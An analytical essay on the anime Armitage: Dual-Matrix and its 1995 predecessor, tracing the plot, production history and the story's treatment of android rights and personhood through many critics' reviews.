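# Armitage: Dual-Matrix (2002) and Its Story of Android Rights

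## The world of the 1995 series: Mars, robots and the Thirds

*Armitage: Dual-Matrix* is a 90-minute Japanese animated film from 2002, directed by Katsuhito Akiyama. It is a sequel to *Armitage III*, a four-part series from 1995. The series was an original video animation (OVA), which is anime sold on video without a television or cinema run. The heroine of both is Naomi Armitage, an android who passes for human and whose existence is illegal. In the sequel she has a partner and a small daughter, and delegates of Earth and Mars are about to vote on whether robots should have rights. Newcomers are at a disadvantage, and Girls With Guns' *Armitage III*, a short review of the film, recommends watching the earlier story immediately beforehand.

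### A colony full of robots

In the series, Mars is an unfinished colony of Earth. Most of the action takes place in Saint Lowell, a city of two-tiered skyscrapers under a sunless sky, with its own bubble of air. Robots were there before most of the people. According to *Get your ass to Mars*, a review of the later feature-length version, the colony first needed them for terraforming, the work of giving the planet air, water and plant life. That work has since stalled, but the robots are still there and many people are still unemployed.

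The story groups its robots by generation. The first were plainly machines, built for industry and security. Seconds look human but cannot reproduce. A Martian company called Conception mass-produces them for menial work, service jobs and sex. They are legal but widely resented. AstroNerdBoy's *Armitage III OAV Review* (2022) explains the resentment in economic terms: a robot costs money to buy and maintain, but it never falls ill or takes a day off, so human Martians reasonably wonder how they will earn a living.

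Thirds look just like humans, are illegal, and were designed to bear children. All but one are female, and most are artists, including a novelist, a painter, a dancer and an actress. The "III" in the series title refers to this generation, and the correct reading is "Armitage the Third".

When the series begins, the public does not know that Thirds exist. Ross Sylibus, a policeman from Chicago, lands at the Saint Lowell spaceport to join the Martian force. His new partner, Armitage, is already confronting a man with a large suitcase. The suitcase contains the body of Kelly McCanon, "the last country singer in the universe", who turns out to be a robot. The killer, René D'anclaude, then breaks into the city's television broadcasts, shows his murders and announces that more robots like her are living among the Martians.

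People who already feared for their jobs respond to this by marching, rioting and burning robots on pyres. According to the wiki TV Tropes, a mob drags the painter Jessica Manning from her home in front of her model, who is probably also her lover, and burns her on top of a heap of other robots. By then Armitage has told Ross that she is a Third herself.

### The policeman who hates robots

Ross sides with the crowd because a robot killed his last partner in Chicago and injured him so badly that he lost a leg. He now walks on an artificial one. He criticizes robots in front of Armitage and cannot understand why she takes offence.

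Ross then gradually becomes more like the robots he hates. A fight with D'anclaude leaves him with more robotic parts. His superiors reject his report of the fight because D'anclaude is officially in hospital under guard. Owen Thomas, who reviewed the third episode for the site Akadot, describes a man losing both of his identities, as a human and as a policeman. Ross gives up his badge and goes after the robot manufacturer on his own. Thomas enjoys the irony that Ross begins to show emotion only once he is partly a machine. Before he and Armitage first sleep together, Ross admits to her that he is part robot too. By the end, in AstroNerdBoy's reading, he regards the Thirds as a race that nobody should fear or hate.

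In his favorable review of the shorter version for THEM Anime Reviews, Isaac Cynova concedes that the story leaves Ross's victory over his hatred partly implied. Personal acquaintance changes Ross more than argument does. Armitage comes closest to making an argument when she asks him why humans made her kind if they don't want them.

### Why the Thirds exist, and why they die

Two scientists, Dr Asakura and the original, human René D'anclaude, developed robot weapons called "assassinroids", which could pass as people until they were close enough to kill. The D'anclaude who murders the Thirds is one of several such robots, all with the human D'anclaude's face. This has understandably confused reviewers. Burgess (2002), in *Armitage III*, calls the killer a human, while the reviewer in *Armitage III* (2006) takes him for a fourth-generation robot.

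Mars was short of children. Most of its settlers were men, because few women came from Earth, where a feminist government held power. Accounts differ on how deliberate this was. AstroNerdBoy says Earth held women back to make the Martian leadership do what it wanted. TV Tropes says women lived so well on Earth that few cared to leave. Schrab's 1999 parents' guide, *Armitage III*, attributes the low birth rate to the Martian environment and does not mention migration. The consequence is much the same in each version. Mars could not replace its own population, so it depended on Earth for people and was in no position to bargain, let alone declare independence.

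So the assassin project acquired a second use. If a robot could already pass for human in company, its makers could go further and build one that would conceive by a human and give birth. In the third episode Armitage learns that any child of hers would be human. Julian, the one male Third, wonders why anybody would have "created a robot who could kick ass and raise kids", and the double origin is the reason. In Armitage the two projects overlap completely. She has a Third's circuit board and chip in an assassinroid's body, Thomas explains, and for a while she thinks her life is worth less because she is not a "real" Third. (Absolute Anime's *Character Profile* of D'anclaude has the scientists building both kinds of robot side by side from the same basic plans, where AstroNerdBoy has the Thirds starting out as assassins. Little in the plot depends on the difference.)

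When Earth found out, its government opposed artificial reproduction on principle and had an obvious interest in keeping Mars weak. It threatened war unless Mars killed the Thirds, and promised to send women migrants in return. The Martian leaders accepted, revived the assassin programme and used it against the Thirds, who had by then scattered into the population under human identities. This is why the army guards the hospital where the real Dr D'anclaude lies, and why Ross's superiors refuse to consider that a second D'anclaude is at large.

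Politics, as well as prejudice, explains the killings. In Absolute Anime's version, Mars wants a treaty, Earth will not negotiate with a strong colony, and popular hatred of robots gives D'anclaude both a cover and a following. Schrab likewise calls the assassinations a power play. The publisher's blurb for the 1997 laserdisc, reproduced in Anime News Network's *Armitage III* (2021), attributes the Thirds to "a nationalist force". That fits the story, since the Thirds were a means to Martian independence and Mars traded them away when Earth set its terms. AstroNerdBoy calls the result genocide and adds that the men in charge evidently valued human women above the androids they had built to replace them.

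But the scheme still depends on the hatred. D'anclaude's broadcasts recruit crowds to do some of the killing in the open, and a government that is secretly destroying its own inhabitants needs a public that will not object. Neither government treats the Thirds as a party to the deal at any stage. A legal right to exist would have been an obstacle to it, and this is a large part of what is at stake in the sequel's robot rights bill. The character who comes closest to conceding such a right is another D'anclaude, who works as Asakura's assistant after being reprogrammed. He cheerfully admits that he used to share his brothers' scorn for the Thirds but can now recognise Armitage's right to exist.

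The story focuses much less on the Seconds. AstroNerdBoy contrasts the Thirds, who have distinct personalities, with the Seconds, which exist to act out male fantasies, and TV Tropes classes the Seconds as not sapient. D'anclaude rigs some of them as walking bombs, and Thomas reports that Ross learns these bombs contain the same boards as the Thirds. This detail makes the line between appliance and person look much less clear than the Martians suppose.

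### A feminist Earth as the villain

The most serious complaint against the series is that it has feminists demand the genocide of sentient female robots, which Steven Pearce, in SF Encyclopedia's *Armitage III*, calls "at best, unbecoming, if not downright crass". He accepts that nearly everyone in the story dislikes robots and that some suspect the Thirds of being a plan to replace women, but he thinks the demand undermines the series' serious points about identity, consciousness and, above all, sexual politics. The TV Tropes contributors expect Western audiences to be uncomfortable for a similar reason, because the heroines' official purpose is to have babies and the villains are the women who want to stop them.

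AstroNerdBoy counts the same politics among the strengths of the series. In this reading, Earth is authoritarian, Mars is libertarian, and the Martian men who use Seconds to live out every fantasy show where unrestrained freedom leads. The series gives this reading some support through its unflattering portrayal of Martian men. Ross's boss remarks drily that the robots on Mars "don't quite reflect a feminist society", and one executive keeps a Second who looks like the cartoon heroine Sailor Moon and kneels to serve him.

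It does not address Pearce's criticism, though. Earth already has a sufficient motive, since any imperial government that wanted its colony weak would want the Thirds gone, whatever its views on women. Making the rulers feminists adds little to that motive and weakens the story, because it sets the freedom of women against the lives of female androids as if the two were incompatible.

Critics have been much kinder to the treatment of discrimination itself. In *Armitage III* (2003), a review for Anime News Network, Dong found the protests against robots and the passion of Armitage's response among the most appealing parts of the series. Dong gave it a B overall and complained about tangents that make sense only half an hour later. Nicoletta Christina Browne, writing for THEM Anime Reviews, thought it far more successful than many of its contemporaries at making its artificial characters human.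 For Browne, Armitage understands better than anyone else in the story how arbitrarily humans have separated themselves from their creations. The series has too little room to develop its material, since the best ideas come in the last episode and D'anclaude never grows beyond "a cackling megalomaniac". In *Armitage III*, a set of ratings for that episode, Thomas gave 8.5 out of 10 for character but only 6 for story, arguing that half an hour could not hold so grand a vision.

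Two reviewers relate the series to real social issues. The 2006 reviewer treats "human" as an idea that excludes others and implies worth, and asks what should happen to an android with a serious flaw. If the android is no more than a toaster, its owner would throw it away, but society does not reason that way about disabled people. Matt Schley, in his Otaku USA article *Armitage III*, sees anti-immigrant feeling in the protests over stolen jobs.

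*Get your ass to Mars* takes the immigrant parallel further, pairing an image of the Martian marches with one of a 2014 anti-Korean march in Tokyo. Its reviewer wonders whether the director and writer noticed the irony of showing so much sympathy for robots in a country that still discriminates against Korean and Filipino workers. The comparison fits the Seconds and their jobs well, but it fits the Thirds less closely because a government built them to order and then agreed to destroy them.

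### Konaka's script and the shorter film

Chiaki Konaka wrote the series with Akinori Endo, and Hiroyuki Ochi directed. Konaka later wrote *Serial Experiments Lain* (1998), another anime about people and their machines. Pearce names two influences, the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954), in which a human detective has a robot for a partner. Konaka himself has acknowledged H. P. Lovecraft's *The Dunwich Horror*, a horror story about a woman who bears children to an inhuman father, as his source. TV Tropes lists the borrowings: Armitage's surname, a murdered Third called Lavinia Whateley, a place called Dunwich Hill and perhaps the reformed D'anclaude's first name, Wilbur.

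Many English-speaking viewers know the story only from Poly-Matrix, the 1996 re-edit that cut some 140 minutes to 90. Its makers recorded it only in English, even for Japanese audiences, with Kiefer Sutherland as Ross and Elizabeth Berkley as Armitage. The cuts removed D'anclaude's rant against robots and religion, and a scene in which Ross plugs himself into a computer network and reflects that he is becoming less human. They also removed the murder victim whose body shows that Thirds can conceive, so the film adds a scene revealing that Kelly McCanon was pregnant.

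Cynova prefers the film, and Schley calls it leaner and tighter. Carlos Ross, however, in another review for THEM Anime Reviews, compares it to a student's crib, which is concise and informative but not as good as the real thing.

Poly-Matrix is also the most likely source of confusion about the story's date. Pearce, Browne and the TV Tropes contributors all set the story in 2046. The 1997 laserdisc text gives 2179, as does the copy for the DVD released the following week, in Anime News Network's *Armitage III*. Burgess also gives 2179 for the OVA, but in a synopsis that follows the publisher's wording almost exactly, so it is hardly independent evidence. The safer date for the OVA is 2046, though the plot does not depend on it.

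The OVA and Poly-Matrix both end with Armitage and Ross surviving a fight with the military. In the OVA, Ross returns to Mars some months later with false identity papers from Earth, and Armitage tells him that she is pregnant. Her papers would let her go on living as a human, but she throws them away. In Pearce's account the couple escape to Earth first, but either way the sequel finds the family on Mars. Poly-Matrix has a similar but more sombre ending, which Schley finds more poignant and the 2006 reviewer likes less. Its closing music passes from the main theme into the sound of a child's music box.

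## The 2002 film: how it was made and its plot about a rights vote

By the autumn of 2001, Poly-Matrix had sold more than 150,000 copies on home video, according to a press release for the sequel from its publisher, Pioneer Entertainment, which Macdonald (2001) reprinted in *Pioneer Entertainment Names Armitage*. AIC, the Japanese studio behind the OVA, also made the new film. Pioneer co-produced it, and the reviewer in DVD Talk's *Armitage* complains about the amount of Pioneer product placement.

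### A mostly new team

Katsuhito Akiyama, who had worked on the fantasy series *El-Hazard*, directed the film. *ARMITAGE DUAL-MATRIX*, an entry in the Japanese film database allcinema, lists Hideki Kakinuma and Nahoko Hasegawa as the writers, in place of Konaka and Endo. Kakinuma had already worked on *Bubblegum Crisis*, an anime about armoured women who fight rogue androids.

The composer also changed, from Hiroyuki Namba to Julian Mack, an American. According to DVD Talk, Akiyama says in a making-of featurette on the American disc that he was afraid of the language barrier but that music crosses all boundaries. He talks more about the storyboard, the sketches that plan each shot, which he thinks determines whether a film succeeds or fails. He would throw an idea away and then go back to the bin for it.

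At least two of the OVA's staff worked on *Dual-Matrix*, although Schley writes in Otaku USA that none of the original staff were involved. Hiroyuki Ochi, who directed the OVA and designed its characters, was character designer and animation director on the film, according to Anime News Network's *Hiroyuki OCHI*. An animation director corrects other animators' drawings, and MovieMeter's *The full cast of Armitage* lists several colleagues who shared that job with Ochi. Takashi Hashimoto, a key animator on the OVA, returned to supervise the animation of machines, as Anime News Network's *Takashi HASHIMOTO (animator)* records. Schley's claim is more accurate for the people who decided the story, because Ochi no longer directed and the OVA's writers did not return.

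Unlike Poly-Matrix, the sequel has a Japanese soundtrack. Ryoka Yuzuki plays Naomi, Hikaru Hanada plays Ross and Kazuhiro Yamaji plays the villain, Demetrio Mardini. For the English version, Pioneer again hired a film star, Juliette Lewis, in her first voice role. Ahmed Best, the voice of Jar Jar Binks in *Star Wars*, plays a robot repairer called Mouse. Skip Stellrecht plays Ross. The Anime Review's *Armitage III* describes him as taking over the part from Kiefer Sutherland, but Stellrecht had already voiced Ross in the English dub of the OVA.

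AIC had finished production by August 2001, according to Anime News Network's *Production of Armitage Sequel complete* (2001). Two months later, *Patlabor 3 and New Armitage Premiere* (Green, 2001) reported that the film would open at the Tokyo International Fantastic Film Festival at the end of October. The festival premiere is probably why some reviewers and databases date the film to 2001. Anime News Network's *Armitage* gives the Japanese release date as 22 March 2002. Although the film is feature-length and premiered at a festival, allcinema classes it as an original video, like the series before it.

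The American release was delayed by almost three weeks, to 25 June. *Armitage Dual-Matrix Details* (Phillips, 2002) lists four editions priced from $19.98 to $69.98. The most expensive came in a lunchbox with a toy Armitage. Pioneer apparently made 15,000 of these, and the reviewer in The Fandom Post's *Armitage III* owns number 5,545.

### A massacre reported as a revolt

The story resumes about six years after *Poly-Matrix*. Hastings's AllMovie synopsis, *Armitage*, sets it in 2185, which fits the publisher's doubtful dating of the earlier story. The safer date for that story would put the sequel in the early 2050s. Ross and Naomi live in Saint Lowell under assumed names, and Ross goes by Kevin Oldman. Their daughter, Yoko, is six.

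On Earth, soldiers under Colonel Strings storm an anti-matter plant where a hidden laboratory is making new Thirds. They kill the androids and the humans who work there. News reports then credit Strings with putting down a robot uprising, and he becomes famous. Naomi knows the reports are false because a dying Third transmitted to her what it saw. She puts on her old clothes and leaves for Earth alone to find the colonel.

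Most accounts agree that the uprising was invented. Pioneer's synopsis calls the riot "a plot to suppress evidence" of illegal research into Thirds, and The Fandom Post's reviewer writes that the soldiers frame the robots for the deaths. Toymania's review of the special edition instead describes a real android revolt, for which the soldiers slaughter the androids. The difference matters to the vote because a real revolt would give people who fear robots at least one fact to support their view, while a revolt staged by Strings would mean they had been deceived. The staged version has better support, including the publisher's, and it also explains why the soldiers kill the human staff, who could have contradicted the news.

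Strings "briefly looks like he will be the antagonist", as TV Tropes puts it, but about twenty minutes into the film gunmen shoot him while Naomi is confronting him. They work for Mardini, an executive of the Earth Robotronics Corporation. (English-language sources also spell his name Maldini and Martini, and disagree about whether he is the corporation's vice president or chief executive.) According to Brian Camp's review in Sci-Fi Central's *Armitage*, Strings had been working for the corporation all along.

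The plant's ownership is harder to establish. According to DVD Talk, the Thirds there were copies of Naomi that could not bear children. Mardini turns out to have replicas with the same defect. Earth Robotronics was most likely destroying evidence of its own illegal work. A robot scare shortly before a vote on robot rights would also have helped the company, and may have been part of its purpose.

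The film also calls a robot uprising the First Error, but reviewers disagree about which event this is. The Anime Guardians (2012), a review blog, applies the name to the staged rebellion at the plant and identifies Mardini as the organiser. Prince Planet Movies (2026), another blog, places the First Error much earlier and describes it as a revolt that robots apparently inspired and that has some connection to the present struggle. In a third version, Strings is already the hero of the First Error when Naomi finds him, and his suppression of it served to hide the existence of the Thirds.

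Pioneer's press release mentions the colonel's "new-found fame" for quelling the riot at the plant, which suggests there was only one event, and a recent one. But the release never uses the term First Error, so an older event remains possible. If there were two, the public's fear of robots rests on a deception that had already worked once, and Strings may have built a career on it. In either case, humans kill Thirds and the public hears that robots attacked humans.

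### How a security guard became a delegate

While Naomi is away, Ross gets into politics by accident. He works as a security guard at Astro Technologies, which wants to create oceans on Mars by bringing in ice asteroids. Terrorists break in and try to blow up the fuel. Ross kills three humans, and the three robots with them escape. The Fandom Post's reviewer says the authorities later catch and destroy the robots. This shifts public debate towards robot rights, already a subject of intense political controversy on both planets.

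The press treats Ross as a hero and questions him about the attack. He replies that robots have rights too. *Mum's a robot*, a blog essay on the film, calls this an outburst that reveals rather too much of what he has come to think. Speaking out is also risky, since he is a wanted man with a false name and an illegal wife. He was a policeman who hated robots when he arrived on Mars, but he now defends them just after some of them have helped to attack his workplace.

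His timing suits Frederick O'Hara, the leader of Mars. Delegates from Earth and Mars will meet in Chicago in two weeks to vote on the robot rights bill, and O'Hara wants Ross to cast one of the Martian votes. He offers an amnesty for the crimes that have kept Ross and Naomi in hiding, and points out what the result could mean for Yoko's future. Ross reluctantly agrees and takes Yoko with him to Chicago, where a robot once killed his partner.

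### What each side wanted from the bill

Published accounts give only a rough idea of the bill. DVD Talk's reviewer understands the question as whether the law should treat robots as it treats humans. The Anime Guardians mentions real wages and the freedom to form unions. No account explains whether the bill distinguishes between Seconds and Thirds. A law on wages would matter most to the Seconds, who do most of the work, but the film does not seem to take them very seriously. The Seconds who work as flight attendants wear thongs, with "Don't Touch!" written on their buttocks. Dong's 2002 Anime News Network review, *Armitage III Dual Matrix DVD*, describes them as "more of a comic touch" than a matter of robotic interest.

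Mars's leaders want the bill because their population is shrinking and the birth rate is still low, and they are keen to bring more robots into society. Camp adds that the colony is seeking independence, which it can hardly sustain without a population of its own. O'Hara also believes that rights for robots would be good for humanity in the long run.

This is a striking reversal for a government that had hunted down the Thirds at Earth's request a few years earlier. It still needs people, but integrating robots now looks like a better way to fill the colony than a bargain with Earth. O'Hara may be sincere, but his case for rights depends on a labour shortage and a low birth rate, and it would weaken if either problem went away. He doesn't argue in any of the summaries that robots themselves are owed rights.

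Earth still wants to keep Mars as a colony, and *Mum's a robot* praises the film's recap of this motive. Accounts of the sequel, however, hardly mention the OVA's feminist government. Earth also has an anti-robot movement, which Pioneer's press release describes as growing more active after the supposed riot.

Mardini opposes the bill for commercial reasons. According to The Anime Guardians, he wants a slave workforce so that his company won't have to pay robots or deal with their unions. TV Tropes likewise says that he plans to mass-produce Thirds as a slave race. He wants workers who never complain and soldiers who are not afraid to die. To produce them, he needs the conception data, which explains how a Third can conceive, because his replicas of Naomi are sterile.

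Workers who produce more workers are worth a fortune to a company that owns them, but far less to one that has to pay them and let them leave, so Mardini has to defeat the bill as well as capture the data. He is allied with Earth's interests, but they agree only that robots should have no rights. Earth fears robots that can reproduce, while Mardini wants to manufacture them in quantity.

Mardini's plan has a problem that none of the reviewers discusses. In the OVA, a Third's child is human, and as far as Mardini can tell, Yoko is human too. If his Thirds bore children, his next generation of workers would be human, and a bill about robots would neither protect nor exclude them. He would have to enslave them under another law or illegally. Perhaps this is why Camp, alone among the reviewers, describes the company's aim as a move from robots to human cloning, though the loose use of "clones"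 for the replicas may also have contributed to that reading. Akiyama says in the featurette that he created Mardini to bring out the two sides of Naomi, the killing machine and the mother. Mardini's plan did not need to be fully consistent for him to serve that purpose.

### The abstention, and what followed

In Chicago, Mardini recognises Kevin Oldman as Ross Sylibus. His agents take Yoko from the hotel while her father is out. The kidnapping serves both of Mardini's aims by giving him leverage over a delegate and over the only person who might have the conception data.

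According to DVD Talk's review and TV Tropes, Mardini demands that Ross vote against the bill. In another account, Ross must only avoid voting for it. He abstains on the promise that he will get his daughter, Yoko, back. This fully meets the second version of the demand, but if the first is right, he has refused part of what Mardini asked and risked Yoko's life. Naomi, who knows nothing of the kidnapping, is shocked that he abstains.

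Both sides have pressured Ross over his vote. O'Hara has offered him his freedom in return for a yes, and Mardini has threatened Ross's child to prevent one. Ross believes in the bill, but that does not settle how he votes. No account mentions a robot among the delegates, and Naomi can only watch, though she has more at stake than anyone in the hall.

None of the published summaries and reviews reports whether the bill passes. They also give no vote count, so it is impossible to tell whether one abstention made a difference. The Anime Guardians comes closest, calling the bill's passage "inevitable" and saying that Mardini wanted to delay it, but this describes his expectations rather than the result. Anime News Network says only that shadowy organisations are working against the vote. After the abstention, reviewers turn to the rescue, which takes up most of the second half, and do not mention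 the bill again.

Mardini's agents had always intended to kill Ross, but Naomi saves him after a car chase. Together they break into Mardini's compound, free Yoko and flee up a space elevator while two of the replicas chase them. Julian, the male Third from the OVA, survives as a program in the network. He takes control of one of those replicas and uses it to kill Mardini.

During the escape, Naomi asks Mouse to broadcast the footage of the massacre across Earth and Mars. This exposes the people who kill Thirds, much as D'anclaude had used a broadcast to expose the Thirds themselves. The broadcast prompts Mardini to send the replicas to stop the family from leaving, so he evidently thinks the footage can hurt him.

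It comes too late for the delegates, who have already voted based on the false story. None of the summaries covers how the public responds, whether anyone proposes a second vote, or whether O'Hara keeps his promise of an amnesty after Ross fails to cast the vote he was sent to cast. The film ends with the family on a Martian beach on Naomi's birthday.

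## What makes an android a person in the film

In the featurette on the American disc, Akiyama explains that "Dual-Matrix" refers to Naomi's two lives, one as a killing machine and the other as a loving human mother, according to DVD Talk's summary of the interview. A reviewer from Rirath.com, whose review is posted alongside those of Ggultra2764 and AstroNerdBoy (2008), assumes that the title refers to the ending, when two copies of Naomi attack her family.

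Akiyama describes Naomi as having a machine side that kills and a human side that looks after a child. In this description, motherhood is what makes her human, where another director might have chosen intelligence or free will. The Anime Review notes the change from *Poly-Matrix*, which explored what it means to be human, to a sequel about a mother whose daughter is missing. In *Armitage III - Dual-Matrix*, a review for the German site powermetal.de, Henri Kramer (2005) thinks the action leaves almost no room for such questions. The reviewer for Heroic Cinema, who had not seen the earlier story, complains that the film has no subtext.

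These critics have a point, because the characters seldom discuss whether androids are persons. Viewers have to infer the film's argument from the characters' actions, and they can reasonably reach different conclusions.

### A death felt on another planet

Naomi is icing Yoko's birthday cake when soldiers attack the anti-matter plant on Earth. Reviewers disagree about what she receives from the dying Third. The Fandom Post's reviewer describes a short video clip, while *Mum's a robot* describes a distress call. According to Rirath.com, the victim sends her its memories. DVD Talk's reviewer says she feels the deaths.

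These descriptions could all fit the same scene, but they suggest different things about Naomi. Any networked device can receive video, whereas if she shares a dying android's memories or feels it die, the scene is about an inner life that both have. Her decision to leave for Earth to find whoever was responsible supports this stronger reading. In the OVA, the same ability had already served a personal purpose. According to TV Tropes, the painter Jessica Manning transmitted a last message to her lover while a mob burned her.

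TV Tropes also notes that Naomi considers the other female Thirds her sisters and Julian her brother. The Anime Guardians calls her a "godawful mother" for abandoning her family without warning, but this is less fair if the dead Thirds are also her family, because she is then torn between two families. According to *Mum's a robot*, she eventually discovers that she values Ross and Yoko even more than her fellow Thirds. The film is full of references to *The Wizard of Oz*, and the reviewer regrets that the writers did not do more with the parallel to Dorothy, who also wants to get home.

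### Mardini's demand and Naomi's answer

Mardini first asks Naomi for the conception data after his gunmen shoot Colonel Strings. She refuses, and he sends a large robot that jams her powers and drives spikes into her body. She overloads it and escapes, badly damaged, to Mouse's repair shop.

Mouse repairs her for a price, but he is also one of Mardini's informants and has copied what he found inside her. The copy contains only recent data. Mouse insists he knows nothing about any conception data, and that if it existed, it would be in what he has already handed over. Mardini doesn't believe him. He has two replicas beat Mouse severely and then throws him out with the rubbish.

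Mardini asks Naomi again when she and Ross break into his compound, this time offering to overlook the damage they have done. She lures him closer as if to tell him, kicks him in the groin, and says that conception in a Third is a matter of true love, not simply data.

This explanation is incomplete, because two scientists designed the Thirds and must have known how to build a body that could carry a child. But it matches what Julian tells Naomi in the OVA about the Thirds being more than machines: "They had souls. It takes more than the right plumbing to procreate." TV Tropes takes this to mean that an android mother needs the capacity for motherly love as well as the right organs. That would explain why Mardini's replicas of Naomi are sterile, even if he copied every part of her.

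Naomi may also be refusing to tell Mardini. Prince Planet Movies says it is vital that the secret of the Thirds stays a secret, which assumes there is one. The plot works either way, but the two readings have different implications for personhood. If the conception data exists, a company could in principle extract the most intimate fact about Naomi and own it. A company couldn't do that if she is telling the truth, because what Mardini wants exists only in her relationship with Ross.

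The problem with her answer is that if Thirds conceive because they can love, a sterile android might seem unable to love. The film comes close to drawing that conclusion about the replicas, although nobody would accept it about a woman who could not have children.

### What Yoko sees

Yoko has grown up without knowing that her mother is an android. She is overjoyed when Naomi rejoins her and Ross during the escape, but recoils when she notices bare metal on Naomi's shoulder, where the replicas have scraped away the skin. The replicas attack again before anyone can explain. Naomi, who has crossed two planets and fought her way through a building, is hurt that her daughter is afraid of her.

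Yoko says very little in this scene or any other. Akiyama says in the featurette that he wanted her actions to speak louder than her words. Dong, in a review for Anime News Network, thinks he succeeded, because the drawn expressions and the placement of the figures convey a complicated relationship with hardly any dialogue. *Mum's a robot* also describes Yoko working through her conflicting feelings mostly in silence, until she accepts Naomi with a small child's "sweet, uncritical affirmation".

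No review mentions anyone giving Yoko a reason to change her mind. Learning that her mother is an android doesn't change how her mother has treated her for six years, and in the end those years seem to matter more to Yoko than what her mother is made of. Ross lost his hatred of robots in much the same way, by getting to know one.

The scene is also ironic, though the reviewers don't mention it, because Yoko shrinks from her mother's metal shoulder but trusts her father, who has an artificial arm and leg. Yoko may even be partly machine herself. She has a photographic memory, and soon afterwards she guides the family to the space elevator from a map she saw only briefly. Mardini believes she is purely human, and the film does not explain her memory, but a viewer could easily conclude that she inherited it from Naomi. If so, no one in the family fits entirely on either side of the division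 between human and machine that frightens her.

### The fight with the replicas

The replicas have Naomi's body and strength, and they move on skates. She holds them off several times so that Ross and Yoko can get away, but they eventually injure her seriously. Mouse, who now wants revenge on Mardini, repairs her a second time. He gives her a program called Heaven's Door, which lets her exceed her normal limits but could kill her if she drains her battery. She uses it and defeats the replicas.

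DVD Talk's reviewer understands the title to mean that Naomi must balance her two lives. Those lives are hard to tell apart in the fight, because she can only protect her child by becoming a more dangerous machine than she was before. The film makes its best argument about personhood by contrasting her with her opponents, the replicas. They have almost the same body and abilities as Naomi, so something else must separate a person from a weapon. The obvious candidate is that Naomi is fighting for people she loves. Kramer describes the replicas as soulless copies, as cold as anything in the *Terminator* films, and says that Naomi's feelings make her more than a perfect copy of a human.

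But this argument works only if the replicas have no inner life, and the film gives viewers little evidence of that beyond their behavior in combat. The Fandom Post's reviewer criticizes their "complete lack of personality" as a dramatic weakness. The Anime Guardians calls them mute, while Girls With Guns calls them "relentless, giggling" killers. Both may be right, since a character can giggle without speaking, but giggling would be strange in something that feels nothing. The film also treats silence inconsistently. Yoko hardly speaks, and Akiyama expects the audience to see deep feeling in her face, while the replicas' silence makes them seem empty.

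The massacre at the start makes this harder to excuse. *Mum's a robot* agrees with DVD Talk that the dead androids were copies of Naomi, so they were much the same kind of being as the replicas. Naomi crosses space to avenge one group of sterile copies and then destroys members of another. She has no choice during the fight, since the replicas are trying to kill her and her family. Still, a character could have wondered whether Mardini had wronged the replicas too by building them to kill.

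Julian uses the last replica to kill Mardini. The film presents this as a rescue, though when D'anclaude controlled Julian in a similar way in the OVA, using a planted virus, it was plainly an attack on him. After the credits, Mouse salvages a replica from the rubbish and repairs it for himself. He may be acting out of sympathy, since Mardini threw him away too, but the replica may also simply have changed owners.

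### Four reasons, and whom they leave out

These scenes and the politics around the rights bill suggest four reasons for treating androids as persons: they have feelings, they can bear human children, humans love them as family, and Mars needs them. All four apply to Naomi, which makes her a sympathetic heroine, but the other androids are better tests of any single reason.

The ability to bear children is a poor test of personhood because it excludes nearly everyone. Seconds and replicas are sterile, Julian no longer has a body, and nothing suggests that Mouse could bear a child. Applied to humans, the test would also exclude every man. Fertility doesn't protect Naomi either, since Mardini hunts her because of it. It better explains why the question of personhood is hard to avoid, since it is awkward to treat an android as equipment when she is the mother of a human child.

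Mars's needs give the Seconds their strongest claim to personhood, because they do so much of the colony's work. But Mardini needs workers too, and he concludes that he should own them. This argument would also do little to support Julian's claim, unless the colony wanted a mind in its network.

The film largely ignores the Seconds, which SF Encyclopedia calls essentially female sexbots. If they have no minds, as TV Tropes claims, it may be right to leave them out, but then it is unclear why a bill about robots' wages matters so much. The flight attendants' "Don't Touch!" joke adds to the uncertainty. The words normally express a person's wish to be left alone, and putting them on a Second is funny only if the audience assumes the wearer has no dignity to lose. A film that supports robot rights should be more careful about that assumption.

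Mouse makes it even harder to dismiss the Seconds. DVD Talk's reviewer says he is "obviously a Second", while another published summary makes him a Third. The Anime Review calls him a "low-end robotic specialist", which could describe either the robot or his trade. Julian was the only male Third in the OVA, which is slight evidence against Mouse being one, though someone could have built him later. Either way, Mouse boasts about his genius, bargains over his fee, betrays a customer, bears a grudge and changes sides. If a Second can do all this, at least some Seconds have minds, and the joke about the flight attendants looks much worse. If he is a Third, he shows that an android can be a person without being a parent or particularly lovable. The film mostly treats him as comic relief, and Heroic Cinema's reviewer remembers him mainly for his squeaky voice.

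Julian is a different case because he no longer has a body. After it was destroyed in the OVA, he survived in the main registry of Mars, where he had also stored what he could of the murdered Thirds. According to TV Tropes, he had not saved enough of the Thirds for them to talk, but he was glad of their company. In the sequel he still helps his friends and says goodbye to them as a hologram, so he has presumably kept his feelings and loyalties. Naomi's love for him does not seem to depend on his body either.

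None of the accounts explains whether a bill about robots would apply to a program, let alone to the silent fragments Julian keeps with him. SF Encyclopedia wanted more about these uploaded minds in the OVA, and the sequel would have been a good place to develop them. If a person can survive without a body, it matters much less whether that body was metal or flesh, and Yoko's fright would be about something superficial.

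Feeling therefore seems the strongest of the four reasons. It covers Naomi, Julian and Mouse, and it leaves open the cases of the Seconds and the replicas, which should stay open until more is known about them. Prince Planet Movies says that Naomi "may have crossed the threshold into consciousness" and feels things as a woman does. It is difficult to know who else has crossed it. The Thirds have an advantage because they look and behave like humans, and the film seldom examines anyone else beyond their appearance.

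### Acceptance at home

Basing rights on being loved as family would leave out robots like the flight attendants, who have no human relatives to speak up for them and need legal protection at least as much as Naomi does. Yoko's acceptance is still the film's best answer to its critics.

The delegates in Chicago are voting on all androids, which many of them know only from false news reports. Even Ross, who knows better, abstains to save his daughter. Yoko has to decide only about her mother, Naomi. She has better evidence than the delegates because she has lived with Naomi all her life, and she doesn't consider birth rates or labour costs. Naomi gets from Yoko, a frightened six-year-old, the recognition that the vote fails to give her. On this reading, the film turns from the bill to the rescue because a law could let Naomi live openly but could not stop her daughter from being afraid of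 her. Dong lends this reading some support and suggests that the film's real purpose may lie in its emotional revelations rather than its action plot.

The defence works well for Naomi, but it can't replace the bill. Yoko had six years of affection for Naomi to weigh against the sight of metal, but most humans on Earth have no such history with a Third. The film comes closest to reaching them through the broadcast of the massacre, which gives them a chance to care about androids they have never met.

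## How critics and viewers have judged the film, 2002 to 2026

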